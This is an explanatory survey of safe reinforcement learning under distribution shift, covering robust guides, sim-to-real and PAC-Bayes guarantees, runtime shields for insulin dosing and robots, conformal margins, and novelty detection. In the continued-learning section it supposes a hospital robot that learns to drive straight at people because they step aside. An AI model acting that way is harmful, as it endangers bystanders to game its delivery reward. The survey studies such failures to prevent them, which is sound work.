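Zubia and colleagues build on *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023), in which one agent, the guide, learns safe behaviour where accidents do no harm and then protects a second agent, the student, as it learns the real task. The earlier method's guarantee requires everything relevant to safety to work identically in both agents' training environments. Zubia and colleagues drop this requirement and make the guide robust by disturbing its commands during training. The guide has no task and receives only a cost for harm and a bonus for distance travelled. Without the bonus, it could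 satisfy its constraint by doing nothing. In the new environment, the student acts until it incurs the first cost of the episode, and then the guide takes over. While the student's costs exceed the limit, it also learns to imitate the guide.

The guarantee assumes that both environments have the same actions, that the guide can observe everything relevant to safety, and that the possible new dynamics differ from each other by a bounded amount. Under these assumptions, a guide that is safe under all dynamics within a large enough distance of the training dynamics is also safe in every possible new environment, because that range includes all of their dynamics. The proof doesn't specify the distance, and a guide that is safe across the whole range may not exist. Designers also generally can't calculate how much noise in training would produce such a guide.

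The guarantee also covers only the guide. Because the student acts until something has gone wrong, the method suits near misses better than catastrophes.

Zubia and colleagues tested guides in a simulator where a small robot drives among hazards. They multiplied its mass and friction by eight values each, from 0.5 to 1.5, which gave 64 combinations. These are the costs for guides trained without noise and with random noise at α = 0.29:

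| Hazards | Cost limit | Worst, no noise | Average, no noise | Worst, with noise | Average, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, fixed | 5 | 805 | 317 | 3.2 | 0.1 |
| Five, in changing places | 8 | 863 | 269 | 96 | 18 |
| Sixteen, in changing places | 25 | 537 | 89 | 859 | 168 |

Noise made the guide safe under every combination in the simplest task. In the second task it greatly reduced the costs but left them above the limit, and in the third the costs rose. A guide trained with less noise (α = 0.12) did much better in the third task, with a worst cost of 90, but the guide trained with that noise level in the second task had a worst cost of 843. Each figure comes from a single batch of guides, so the results do not show which noise level is best. Training against the adversary had no clear advantage over random noise, since the best guide trained with random noise had a lower worst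 cost in all three tasks than the best one trained against the adversary.

A robust guide can also make a student's training less safe. The guide from the first task had a worst cost of only 3.2 when acting on its own. But when it guided a student that chose its actions partly at random, the student's initial cost in the worst environment was almost three times that of a student learning alone. Zubia and colleagues point out that a very cautious guide may give a student little useful experience. In the second task, with a heavy robot on a slippery floor, the guide from the table kept the student's training safe almost from the start. Designers therefore need to test the guide and student together.

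### When designers can measure the mismatch

Designers sometimes know how their simulator differs from the real machine, and can then estimate the loss of safety. Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, trained a drone policy on a simplified model in which the drone tilts instantly to any angle the policy requests. On the full simulated drone, a separate controller had to produce the tilt, which took time. If the chance of an unsafe run is at most p in the simplified model, then on the full drone

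P(safe run) ≥ 1 − p − L(e₀ + βD) / (1 − ρ).

Here e₀ is the initial tilt error, D is a limit on the total change in the requested tilt over a run, and β is how much each change adds to the error. ρ is the share of the error that remains after each step, and L is how strongly tilt error affects the drone's movement.

For example, when e₀ = 0, β = 1, D = 0.5 and L = 0.1, the guaranteed chance of a safe run falls by 10 percentage points if the controller halves the error at each step (ρ = 0.5). It falls by 50 points if 90% of the error remains after each step. Designers can compensate by requiring a smaller p in training or by improving the controller.

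Rabiei and colleagues ran the policy from 100 starting conditions with each of many controller settings. Violations occurred only with controllers that were both slow and poorly damped. For each of the other settings, 100 runs without a violation support a failure rate below about 3%. The formula assumes that the simplified model is exact apart from the delay in tilting, so it does not account for wind, which neither model includes.

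### Sim-to-Lab-to-Real and the PAC-Bayes bound

Another way to estimate safety in new environments is to sample many of them. *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2022) used this approach to train a four-legged robot to navigate furnished rooms with a camera.

In the Sim stage, the robot practises in simulated rooms with random furniture and camera angles. It learns a policy for reaching the target and a backup policy for avoiding obstacles. It also learns to predict how close it will come to an obstacle if it takes a proposed action and the backup policy then takes over. When the predicted distance is too small, a shield hands control to the backup policy immediately. Because the robot predicts distance, it can learn from near misses as well as collisions.

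The policy for reaching the target also receives a list of random numbers, which stays fixed during each run. Different numbers lead to different routes around the furniture, so one network represents a distribution of policies. Training rewards variety among these routes.

In the Lab stage, the designers collect a sample of rooms from the kind of place where the robot will work. They keep the shield on, freeze the networks, and adjust only the distribution of the random numbers so that successful routes become more common. In the Real stage, the robot enters rooms it has never seen, with a guarantee calculated from its Lab results.

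The guarantee is a *PAC-Bayes bound*. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and the Bayesian part is a comparison between the distribution of policies before and after the Lab stage, P₀ and P. Each run receives a score from 0 to 1, and any collision makes it 0. If R_lab is the average score in N Lab rooms and R_new is the expected score in new rooms from the same source, then with probability at least 1 − δ

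R_new ≥ R_lab − √[(KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N / δ)) / (2N)].

KL(P‖P₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the Lab stage has moved the distribution. Large changes weaken the guarantee because they could mean that the policies have adapted to peculiarities of the Lab rooms. This correction lets the designers use the same rooms for training and for the guarantee, which the 3/n rule does not allow.

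With a Lab score of 0.80, a divergence of 10 and δ = 0.01, a thousand rooms guarantee an expected score of about 0.70. A hundred rooms guarantee only 0.50. Hsu and colleagues accordingly say that the method needs at least a few hundred Lab environments. In their main experiment they used a thousand:

| Measure | Guaranteed | New simulated rooms | Real rooms (30 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached target safely, with shield | 70.1% | 78.6% | 76.7% |
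| No collision, with shield | 70.8% | 79.4% | 86.7% |
| Reached target safely, no shield | 29.7% | 36.6% | 43.3% |
| No collision, no shield | 30.4% | 36.7% | 43.3% |

All the measured rates were above the guaranteed ones, and the policies with a shield did far better. In simpler rooms, leaving out the Lab stage of training increased failures in new rooms by 8% to 16%, and leaving out the Sim stage increased safety violations during Lab training by 11% to 65%. But a guarantee of 70.8% still allows a collision in almost three runs out of ten, which would be unacceptable in a hospital.

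The bound applies to the average over rooms from the same source, so it can hold even if the robot always collides in some of them. The hospital would have to find those rooms by other means.

Hsu and colleagues state that the bound assumes no shift between Lab and Real, so it is not guaranteed to hold for rooms from a different source. Their Lab was a simulator with realistic layouts, so the move to a physical building was a shift that the theorem did not cover. They chose ten real locations with furniture and difficulty similar to those in the Lab. The good results there are encouraging evidence about similar rooms, but weak evidence about a hospital ramp if the Lab contained only flat floors.

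### Is broad training enough?

In the flights and robot-hand experiments, randomised training produced skills that worked on physical machines. These experiments mainly demonstrate skill, and safety can transfer less well than skill. They therefore give only limited support to the argument that sufficiently broad training makes other safeguards unnecessary because nothing in deployment would be novel. *SPiDR* (2025) provides more relevant evidence. It adds formal safety guarantees to ordinary randomised training, and its policies, trained entirely in simulation, met their safety constraints on two real robots and were substantially safer than those of other methods.

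Results from Hsu and colleagues count against the argument. The policies they trained without a shield had practised in hundreds of randomised rooms and a thousand Lab rooms, yet collided in more than half of their real runs. These policies were rewarded only for reaching the target, so the result is weaker evidence against broad training that also penalises collisions.

Training with a cost limit has its own weakness, because the policy may go right up to the limit in training. If the limit is 0.5 near misses and the policy averages exactly 0.5 across the simulators, it will break the limit on any real floor that is slightly worse than the average. More realistic simulators make the excess smaller but do not remove it. Designers can leave a margin below the limit, but this somewhat reduces performance.

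Choosing the range is a harder problem, because designers have to do it before they know what the agent will meet. Training a robot on thousands of friction values does not prepare it for a child who runs out of a doorway. Neither the robust objective nor the PAC-Bayes bound offers any protection outside the range. A policy may still cope there, but designers would have to test whether it does. Broad training is worthwhile for conditions that designers can describe and simulate, but the evidence does not justify removing the other safeguards.

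### Updating an agent without losing its earlier safety

Since training cannot cover every condition, designers will sometimes have to retrain an agent after deployment. Retraining for a new task can undo safe behaviour on the old one. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) prevents this by limiting how much each parameter of the network can change.

One method starts by listing every state in the old task (the source task) where some action could lead directly to harm, along with the safe actions in that state. It then calculates a range for each network parameter, such that any network with all its parameters in range prefers a safe action in every listed state. After that, the network is trained on the new task with an ordinary algorithm. Whenever an update moves a parameter out of its range, the method resets it to the nearest permitted value.

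To certify the ranges, they calculate a lower limit on the total probability that any permitted network gives to the safe actions in each listed state. This limit must exceed M/(M + 1), where M is the largest number of safe actions in any of these states. For example, if three of four actions are safe, it must exceed 0.75. At least one safe action then has a probability above 0.25, while the unsafe one has less than 0.25, so the most probable action is safe.

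Anisimov and colleagues tested the method on Frozen Lake, a small grid game in which an agent must avoid holes in the ice. The new task had holes in different places. They compared the method with ordinary retraining and with elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to parameters that mattered for the old task.

| Method | Dangerous states handled safely, old task | Safe runs, old task | Success, new task |
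|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |

After ordinary retraining, the agent acted unsafely in only 12% of the dangerous states, but its usual route passed through them, so nine runs in ten failed. SafeAdapt kept the agent safe on the old task without reducing success on the new one, although performance on the new task fell somewhat on larger grids. SafeAdapt does not necessarily preserve skill on the old task. In a second game, about collecting apples, the agent still avoided every poisoned apple in the old task, but its reward there fell from 1.96 to 0.91.

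The guarantee covers only the source task because the list of dangerous states comes from that task. A retrained delivery robot would still avoid the office stairs, but a hospital ramp is not on the list. The designers could add the ramp if they knew about it, but they would first have to train the robot to handle it, because the method requires the existing policy to be safe in every listed state. The method also needs a finite list of states, so the designers would have to divide a robot's continuous positions and speeds into cells.

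### Agents that keep learning in deployment

SafeAdapt's guarantee also assumes that the agent always takes its most probable action. An agent that learns by trial and error must sometimes take other actions, which may be unsafe even when the most probable one is safe. If it keeps learning this way after deployment, it will continue to try actions with unknown results around patients and visitors.

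Continued learning also makes earlier tests less informative, because each update produces a different policy. If the robot learns every night and its designers want 300 clean runs for each new version, they need about 110,000 runs a year. They could test less often if they limited how much the policy can change between tests and kept the last tested version as a fallback.

The designers also have less control over what the agent learns. They choose the training tasks, but users and circumstances determine what happens in deployment. A hospital robot that earns reward for quick deliveries may learn to drive straight at people because they step aside. If all the hospital's robots share what they learn, the habit could spread before anyone notices it.

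A language-model agent can learn by saving notes and reading them in later tasks, without any change to its parameters. People can inspect these notes and delete a bad lesson, which is much harder once the lesson is in the parameters. But an agent with months of notes may behave differently than it did when evaluators tested it with an empty memory, so they need to test it with realistic notes too.

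Designers can avoid exploration in deployment by freezing the policy, recording what happens and retraining in a simulator. The robot will then repeat any mistake until the next version is ready, unless something else stops it.

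## Keeping a shield on after deployment

Designers can keep a shield running after deployment to block a frozen policy's harmful actions. This is harder than shielding in training, because the situation may be new to the shield's model as well as to the policy. A shield for a physical machine or a patient can forecast quantities such as distance or glucose. The actions of language-model agents are harder to forecast, so a monitor is usually used to block the harmful ones.

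### One decision of the diabetes shield

Kwon and colleagues tested whether a shield could restore the safety that their diabetes policies lost on unseen patients, without retraining. Every five minutes, the policy assigns a probability to each combination of insulin dose and meal size, each of which has a few fixed levels. The shield takes the policy's most probable doses and pairs each with every meal size. For each pair, a neural network forecasts the patient's glucose up to two hours ahead. The shield flags the pair if the forecast drops below 80 milligrams per decilitre at any point, or rises above an upper threshold somewhat under 180. The healthy range is 70 to 180, so both thresholds leave a margin for forecast errors.

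The shield makes flagged actions less likely but does not rule them out. It multiplies their probabilities by e^β, where β is −5, −10 or −15 depending on the algorithm, and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose that the policy gives probability 0.6 to a large dose, 0.3 to a small dose and 0.1 to no dose, and that the shield flags only the large dose. With β = −5, the probability of the large dose falls to 1%. A stronger penalty is needed when the policy strongly favours a flagged action. If the policy had given the large dose 99%, β = −5 would leave it at 40%, while β = −10 would reduce it to about 0.4%.

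The shield has some fixed rules that don't need a forecast. When glucose is below 60, it forces a rescue meal of, for example, 15 grams of carbohydrate and blocks insulin. Between 70 and 180, it discourages every dose above the two lowest levels. If the patient's recorded history is too short for a forecast, the shield uses only these rules.

The shield pauses its forecast checks between 60 and 80, because noise in this range can trigger repeated, unnecessary corrections. The checks would be of little use there anyway, since every forecast would start below the threshold of 80. The simulated patients refuse insulin below 70 with or without the shield, but between 70 and 80 they can still receive a small dose that no forecast has checked.

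The published rule has a similar weakness when glucose is already too high. Every dose the shield checks then breaks the upper threshold from the start, so the penalties cancel out among the checked doses. They only move probability towards any doses the shield did not check.

### What the theorem guarantees

The guarantee depends on how often the forecast is too optimistic. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the forecast never overestimates glucose by more than 10 during the period it covers. Then, if the forecast for an action stays at or above 80, real glucose stays at or above 70 with probability at least 1 − δ. A matching result holds for high glucose.

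A day contains 288 five-minute checks, so δ = 0.01 would allow an average of about 2.9 failures of the bound per day. Not every failure harms the patient, because a large overestimate matters only if real glucose also falls below 70. Failures would also tend to cluster, since successive forecasts cover overlapping periods. Still, an average of one failure every 100 days would require a δ of about 0.000035.

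The assumption also covers only one action at a time, but the shield compares several and permits those with good forecasts. This favours actions whose forecasts are too optimistic. With 12 candidates and δ = 0.01, the chance that the forecast overestimates at least one of them by more than 10 could be as high as 12%.

The size of the real forecast errors is a more serious problem. Kwon and colleagues set the margin at 10, about twice the forecaster's root-mean-square error on held-out days, which was 4.4. But on an unseen test set, the mean absolute error ranged from about 8 for adults with type 2 diabetes to 30 for children with type 1, and it exceeded the margin in five of the nine patient groups. In those groups, δ could be as low as 0.01 only if almost all the large errors were underestimates. So although the theorem is correct, its assumption probably fails for many of the patients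 who need the shield most.

### How much the shield helped

The shield still often improved control. Even if the forecast is wrong by 20, the shield can flag a dose that would send glucose far below 70. The table gives the change in time in range, in percentage points, when the researchers added the shield to each policy.

| Algorithm | Type 1, pump | Type 2, pump | Type 2, no pump |
|---|---|---|---|
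| PPO-Lag | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
| CPO | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| RCPO | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 |
| CRPO | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| CUP | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| TRPO-Lag | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |
| FOCOPS | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 |
| PCPO | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |

Judged by average scores, 2 of the 24 combinations in the table met both safety requirements (time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5) without the shield, and 14 met them with it. In type 2 diabetes with a pump, CPO reached a time in range of 95%.

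PCPO gained little because the shield can only choose among the actions a policy proposes, and PCPO proposed poor ones. Among patients without a pump, glucose became more variable with three of the algorithms. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to rescue meals, which raise glucose quickly. The largest gain in that group, 11.8 points for CRPO, has a reported spread of exactly zero between runs, which suggests it comes from a single run.

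The gains were also smaller in a second set of tests, of patients who did not always follow the advice. Even when patients followed all of it, the average gain over the three types of treatment was 3.5 points for CPO and 5.6 for PPO-Lag, compared with 7.8 and 8.9 in the main results, although these tests used the penalty that gave each algorithm its best score. When patients accepted only half the advice, PPO-Lag still gained 5.0 points. The shield therefore seems to help competent policies fairly reliably, but a gain of 14 points is a best case.

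### Learning the new dynamics during use

One way to reduce forecast errors is to let the shield's model adjust to the patient or machine it is working with. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, did this for simulated robots whose mass, friction and other physical properties changed between episodes. The robots could not observe these properties directly. Before deployment, a neural network learned several basic patterns of motion, g₁ to g_k. During use, the shield predicts the next state as a weighted sum of them:

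predicted next state = b₁g₁(s, a) + … + b_k g_k(s, a).

It finds the weights b that best fit the robot's recent movements, which takes one small calculation and no retraining.

Suppose the delivery robot's model has one pattern for dry floors, where it stops in 0.5 metres, and one for wet floors, where it needs 1.5 metres. If its recent movements fit a mixture of 70% dry and 30% wet, the model predicts a stopping distance of 0.8 metres, so the shield intervenes earlier than it would on a dry floor. But if the robot has not braked or turned since reaching the new floor, its recent movements contain little information about grip.

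The tests used physical values outside the training range and added more obstacles. The shield, combined with a training method that discouraged risky actions, kept violations low while the robots still performed their tasks well. Several competing methods did worse even though they received the true physical values. Episodes took 5% to 45% longer to run than with the basic policy. The diabetes forecaster adapts to each patient in a similar way, but this reduced its error by only 1% to 10%, so personal weights evidently cannot make up for everything the basic patterns lack.

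Adaptation also takes time, and harm can happen before it is complete. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding* describes a shield that infers the new task from the agent's history and predicts the future cost of each action. In two simulated navigation tasks, costs were higher with the shield than without it at first, and became lower only from the second or third episode.

Old data can slow adaptation. The shield of Brorholt and colleagues becomes more accurate as it records transitions, but it relies on their probabilities staying the same. Suppose a robot slipped on 10 of its first 1,000 crossings of a corridor, and new floor polish then raises the chance of slipping to 30%. After 20 more crossings with 6 slips, an estimate that pools all the data is only 16/1,020, or 1.6%. Designers can discard or down-weight old records, but the estimate is then based on fewer observations.

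### Setting the margin by conformal prediction

Even an adapted model makes errors, so the shield needs a margin. *Conformal prediction* calculates one from past errors without assuming that they follow any particular distribution. If there are t past errors and the acceptable chance of failure is δ, the margin is the q-th smallest error, where

q = (t + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up to a whole number.

The next error is then no larger than the margin with probability at least 1 − δ, provided the past and next errors are *exchangeable*, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely.

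Suppose nine past forecasts overestimated glucose by 1, 2, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8, 11 and 17. For δ = 0.2, q is 8, so the margin is the eighth-smallest error, 11, and the shield should use a threshold of 81 to protect the limit of 70. This works because the next error is equally likely to fall in any of the ten places in the ranking, and it exceeds the eighth-smallest past error only if it falls in the top two. For δ = 0.1, the margin is 17 and the threshold is 87. For δ = 0.05, q is 10, but there are only nine errors, so the method gives no finite margin. It needs at least 19 past errors for δ = 0.05 and 99 for δ = 0.01. Meeting the standard of one failure in 100 days would require about 28,800 past errors, the number of checks in those 100 days.

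Novel states break the assumption of exchangeability. The diabetes forecaster's mean error was about 13 for adults with type 1 diabetes and 30 for children, so a margin based on adults' errors would be much too small for children. Collecting more data from adults would make the margin more precise, but it would still be too small for children.

*Adaptive conformal prediction* updates the margin during use, widening it when errors exceed it too often. The robot shield used this method with a target of errors exceeding the margin on 2% of steps. The target is a long-run average, so 20 such errors in 1,000 steps would meet it even if all 20 occurred together when the robot first reached a wet floor.

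Kwon and colleagues also proved a bound for the robot shield. If its model's errors stay within the margin with probability at least 1 − δ, the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most

δ + ε(1 − δ),

where ε allows for the shield failing to find a safe action. With δ = 0.02, the bound is 2% if ε is zero, but 11.8% if ε is 0.1. The theorem does not determine ε, which can be as large as 1, and in that case the bound guarantees nothing. The researchers themselves warn of "false confidence" in conditions that the model's data covered poorly.

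### Changing the safety limit during use

The definition of danger can change as well as the dynamics. In the driving shield of Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, the permitted cost of each action depends on how much of a total cost budget remains:

limit = (remaining budget / remaining steps) × traffic factor.

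The traffic factor is at most 1 and falls when traffic is dense or changes quickly. With a budget of 10 units for 100 steps, the limit starts at 0.1 in light traffic. If the agent has used 8 units after 50 steps, it has 2 left for the remaining 50, so the limit falls to 2/50 = 0.04. Dense traffic might halve that to 0.02.

In four simulated driving tasks, the shield reduced the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%, and the improvement held as traffic became less predictable. The baseline was the same policy without a shield, so the results do not show how much the adjustable limit improved on a fixed one.

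Some limits are hard to express as a number, such as keeping small objects out of one part of a table. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets a user specify such a limit with a photograph of the outcome to avoid. The shield relies on a *world model*, a neural network that predicts, in compressed form, how the camera's view will change. A second network learns to measure how similar two views are in the respects that matter for safety. The shield intervenes if it predicts that the scene will become too similar to the photograph.

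The researchers used conformal prediction to set the threshold at which two images count as too similar. For a test on a real robot arm, which swept small objects across a table, they labelled pairs of images as similar or not by comparing the objects' positions. They chose a threshold that would recognise at least 90% of similar pairs, provided that new pairs resemble the labelled ones. During the test, the objects entered the forbidden area in under 2% of states. The shield also recognised a forbidden area that lay between two others, which three shields built for fixed areas missed.

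The calibration covers the comparison of images but not the prediction of where the robot's actions will lead. In a simulated driving task with 250 starting positions from which the car could have stayed safe, the shield kept it safe in 92.4% of runs. A shield built for one fixed danger did so in 90.8%, so flexibility did not reduce safety in this task, but both shields sometimes failed when a safe route existed. Agrawal and colleagues point out that the method adapts only to images like those in the world model's training. If the delivery robot's world model had never seen liquid, a photograph of spilled soup might not make the robot more careful with soup.

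### When no safe action is left

A perfect forecast is of little help if every available action leads to harm. Consider the delivery robot driving at 1 metre per second down a ramp that drops 1 metre for every 12 metres of horizontal distance. If θ is the slope's angle and μ measures the floor's grip, the strongest braking slows the robot at a rate of

9.8 × (μ cos θ − sin θ) metres per second squared.

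On a dry ramp with a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.6, the robot stops in about 10 centimetres. On a wet ramp with μ = 0.3, it needs about 24. If someone has spilled soap and μ is 0.08, friction is too weak to overcome the slope, and the robot speeds up even with full braking. The only safe choice is to stay off the ramp, but a shield that checks only one or two steps ahead could detect the danger too late.

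Shields differ in what they do at that point. The robot shield of Kwon and colleagues performs the sampled action with the best safety score, even if that score is below the safe level. Brorholt and colleagues allow every action whose estimated chance of staying safe is within a set margin of the highest. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding* has a strict version that takes the action with the lowest predicted cost and a standard version that only makes costly actions less likely. If 3 units of the cost budget remain and an action's predicted cost is 5, the standard version multiplies the action's weight by e^(−2), or about 0.14. All these rules favour less harmful actions, but they rely on the same model whose errors may have brought the agent to that point.

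The shield may also miss a safe action because it is not among the candidates. If the robot shield samples its candidates from a policy that almost never brakes hard in places that look like an ordinary corridor, the sample may not include hard braking. Designers can avoid this by always including the backup controller's action among the candidates.

Stronger guarantees rely on assumptions that rule this problem out. Tomashevskiy assumes that every state the agent reaches has an action within the current limit. Underestimating a cost can break this assumption. If the agent then exceeds its budget, the limit becomes negative, and no action has a negative cost. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* guarantees that no violation happens, but requires a supplied backup controller, a starting state from which that controller is safe, and a model that includes every possible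 transition, however unlikely.

This last approach can remain safe under a distribution shift without further learning, as long as the model already allows for the changed conditions. A model that allows the grip to be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.6 covers a dry ramp and a wet one, but not a soapy one. If the designers extend the range down to 0.08, the shield has to keep the robot off the ramp. They must then decide whether the hospital can do without deliveries by that route.

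### Fixed rules, forecasts and combinations of the two

Fixed rules avoid forecast errors because they depend only on current measurements. Kwon and colleagues compared their shield with rules similar to those in commercial insulin pumps. The rules force a rescue meal and block insulin when glucose is below 70. They also block insulin when glucose is below 100 and falling. They force a correcting dose when glucose is above 250, unless at least 2 units of insulin are still active. The results for unseen patients with type 1 diabetes were as follows.

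| Policy | Shield | Time in range | Low-glucose events | High-glucose events | Risk index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | None | 81.7% | 12.4% | 0.3% | 4.8 |
| CPO | Fixed rules | 82.7% | 1.8% | 7.1% | 6.0 |
| CPO | Forecasts and rescue rule | 86.9% | 5.5% | 0.2% | 3.2 |
| PPO-Lag | None | 78.7% | 13.3% | 2.0% | 5.5 |
| PPO-Lag | Fixed rules | 73.2% | 3.5% | 14.2% | 9.4 |
| PPO-Lag | Forecasts and rescue rule | 85.8% | 4.0% | 2.4% | 3.9 |

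The fixed rules reduced low glucose more than the forecasts did, but led to much more high glucose. Insulin takes hours to act, so a large correcting dose can push glucose too low later, and the rescue meal that follows can push it too high again. Forecasts can account for these delayed effects. They gave the better overall result for both policies, but someone who regards low glucose as the catastrophe to avoid might still prefer the fixed rules for CPO. The fixed rules did better than the forecasts with the very poor PCPO policy among patients without a pump.

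The better shield in this comparison combined forecasts with a fixed rescue rule, so the experiment does not show how forecasts would have performed alone. Combining them makes sense because the rescue rule at 60 still works if the forecaster fails completely. However, that rule acts only after glucose has fallen below the healthy range, and accurate forecasts can let the shield act earlier. Both depend on the glucose sensor, so neither protects against a faulty reading.

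Computing time can limit the use of forecasts. The tests took 84 to 434 seconds with forecasts, 25 to 34 with fixed rules and 2 to 11 without a shield. Forecasts are fast enough for an agent that decides every five minutes, but a robot that chooses ten actions a second would need a faster model or fewer candidates. It could also skip the forecast when no hazard is close. The robot shield in *Adaptive Shielding* does this, and ran its full check at only 7% to 29% of steps.

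Designers can also have the shield compare its forecast with what happened after each action. If the errors exceed the margin, the shield stops relying on forecasts and applies stricter fixed rules, such as a walking-pace speed limit. The delivery robot can detect a change in its stopping distance only by braking, so it should test its brakes at low speed on the level floor before a ramp, although this test would not reveal soap halfway down.

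## Having the agent recognise unfamiliar states and ask for help

A shield can block only the kinds of harm that its designers described. Plaut gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered counter and then finds a vase there. The robot's training data are consistent with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral. More computation on the same data would not settle which is correct, but a person could tell it in seconds. The robot therefore has to notice that the situation is unfamiliar, ask for help, and avoid doing harm until it gets an answer.

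### Estimating how unfamiliar a state is

The simplest estimate is the distance from the current state s to the nearest training state:

u(s) = min ‖s − s′‖, over all training states s′.

The measured distance between a new state and the training states depends heavily on how the designers describe the state. If a delivery robot's state includes the floor's slope in degrees and the brightness of the walls on a scale from 0 to 255, new paint can change the distance far more than a ramp does. The designers need to know which features matter for safety and give them more weight.

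Another method is to train several networks on the same data, starting from different random weights, and measure how much they disagree. In an ordinary corridor, five networks might output speeds of 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 0.05. At the top of an unfamiliar ramp, they might output 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.4, with a standard deviation of 0.41. But networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake, and then their agreement is misleading.

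Designers can also train a classifier to recognise familiar states. An ordinary classifier needs examples of unfamiliar states too, which designers rarely have. Deep SVDD needs only familiar states. It trains a network to map them close to a single central point, and a new state's distance from that point serves as a measure of how unfamiliar it is.

Outsiders usually can't measure how far an input is from a language model's training data, because developers rarely publish that data. The probability a model assigns to its own answer is a possible substitute. Plaut and co-workers tested 15 models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. Models tuned for chat were poorly calibrated, meaning that these probabilities did not match how often the answers were correct. Answers with higher probabilities were still more likely to be correct, especially in the more capable models. Designers can therefore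 use the probabilities to decide when a model should ask for help, provided they set the threshold using answers they have checked.

### Setting the threshold

Whatever the estimate, the designers must set a threshold for how unfamiliar a state has to be before the agent asks for help. Suppose the delivery robot makes 10,000 decisions a day, 100 of them in novel states. Its unfamiliarity score is normally distributed, with a mean of 0 in familiar states and 2 in novel ones, and a standard deviation of 1 in both. The robot asks whenever the score exceeds the threshold.

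| Threshold | Novel states missed per day | Needless requests per day |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84 | 13 |
| 2 | 50 | 225 |
| 1 | 16 | 1,571 |
| 0 | 2 | 4,950 |

Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 adds about 40 needless requests for each extra novel state the robot catches. Lowering it from 1 to 0 adds about 250. If the designers consider a missed novel state 99 times as bad as a needless request, the threshold that minimises total harm is exactly 1. If they consider it 1,000 times as bad, the best threshold is −0.16, and the robot asks for help in 56% of familiar states. A better detector would help more than any choice of threshold. If scores in novel states centred on 4, a robot with a threshold of 2 would miss only two novel states a day and still make 225 needless requests.

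In practice, designers can measure scores in familiar states but not in novel ones, so they can choose only the rate of needless requests. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) sets the threshold at a percentile of the agent's confidence in its most probable action, recorded at every step in training. The agent asks for help when its confidence falls below the threshold, so with a threshold at the 20th percentile it would have asked at about a fifth of the training steps.

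### Stopping, and acting pessimistically

An agent that detects an unfamiliar state can stop. Plaut describes a test of this with 12 language models on 144 simulated tasks involving tools. The researchers added an instruction to quit if, among other things, the agent could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. Another language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. On average, safety rose by 0.40 and helpfulness fell by 0.03. Mentioning only that the agent could quit raised safety by 0.17. The researchers did not test a general reminder to be careful for comparison, so the option to quit may not be what improved safety. The study is from 2025, and newer models may respond differently.

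An agent that has to keep working can instead be pessimistic, treating unfamiliar states as less promising than familiar ones. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) developed SafeQIL for tasks in which people can demonstrate safe behaviour but cannot write down the rules they follow. The agent receives 40 human demonstrations and then practises in a simulator, where it observes the task reward but gets no signal when it breaks a rule. A classifier learns to tell the demonstrated states from those the agent reaches by itself, and gives each state a probability φ(s) of belonging with the demonstrations.

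SafeQIL uses this probability in two ways. The lower φ(s) is, the more the task reward gives way to a penalty of log φ(s), which is −0.7 when φ is 0.5 and −4.6 when φ is 0.01. The method also discourages the agent from expecting more from an undemonstrated state than from the closest demonstrated one. If Q(s,a) is the estimated future reward of action a in state s, and B is the estimate for the closest demonstrated state, training adds a loss of

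(1 − φ(s)) × max(0, Q(s,a) − B)².

With φ = 0.1 and B = 20, an estimate of 26 adds a loss of 32.4, while an estimate of 15 adds nothing. A shortcut through undemonstrated states therefore cannot seem much better than the demonstrated route, however much reward it appears to offer.

Papadopoulos and Vouros compared SafeQIL with an ordinary agent that only maximised reward. The human demonstrators had a cost of zero in every task.

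| Task | Cost, ordinary agent | Cost, SafeQIL | Reward, ordinary agent | Reward, SafeQIL | Reward, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 49.2 | 34.2 | 27.5 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
| Circle within boundaries | 392.2 | 29.3 | 58.8 | 27.1 | 24.3 |
| Press buttons | 299.3 | 70.1 | 19.5 | −3.8 | 14.1 |
| Push an object | 245.4 | 57.2 | 1.5 | −0.6 | 7.5 |

Pessimism reduced the cost in every task, but never to the human level, and in the last two tasks the agent had a negative reward. Removing the limit B in the first task lowered the average cost from 34 to 29, but made results vary much more between training runs. The limit therefore seems to make learning more consistent rather than safer. The tests used the same tasks as training. In a novel state, φ(s) could be unreliable, because the classifier's training data would contain nothing like it from either the demonstrators or the agent.

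### Collecting corrections where the agent goes wrong

Pessimism keeps an agent close to the situations in its training data. To learn how to behave elsewhere, the agent needs information from a teacher. Ross and colleagues introduced the standard way to collect this information, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), to remedy compounding errors. The agent runs its current policy, and the teacher labels the states it reaches with the correct actions. The designers add these labelled states to all the earlier examples, retrain the agent and repeat. If the delivery robot strays into a service corridor, its next training set includes the correct actions for getting out.

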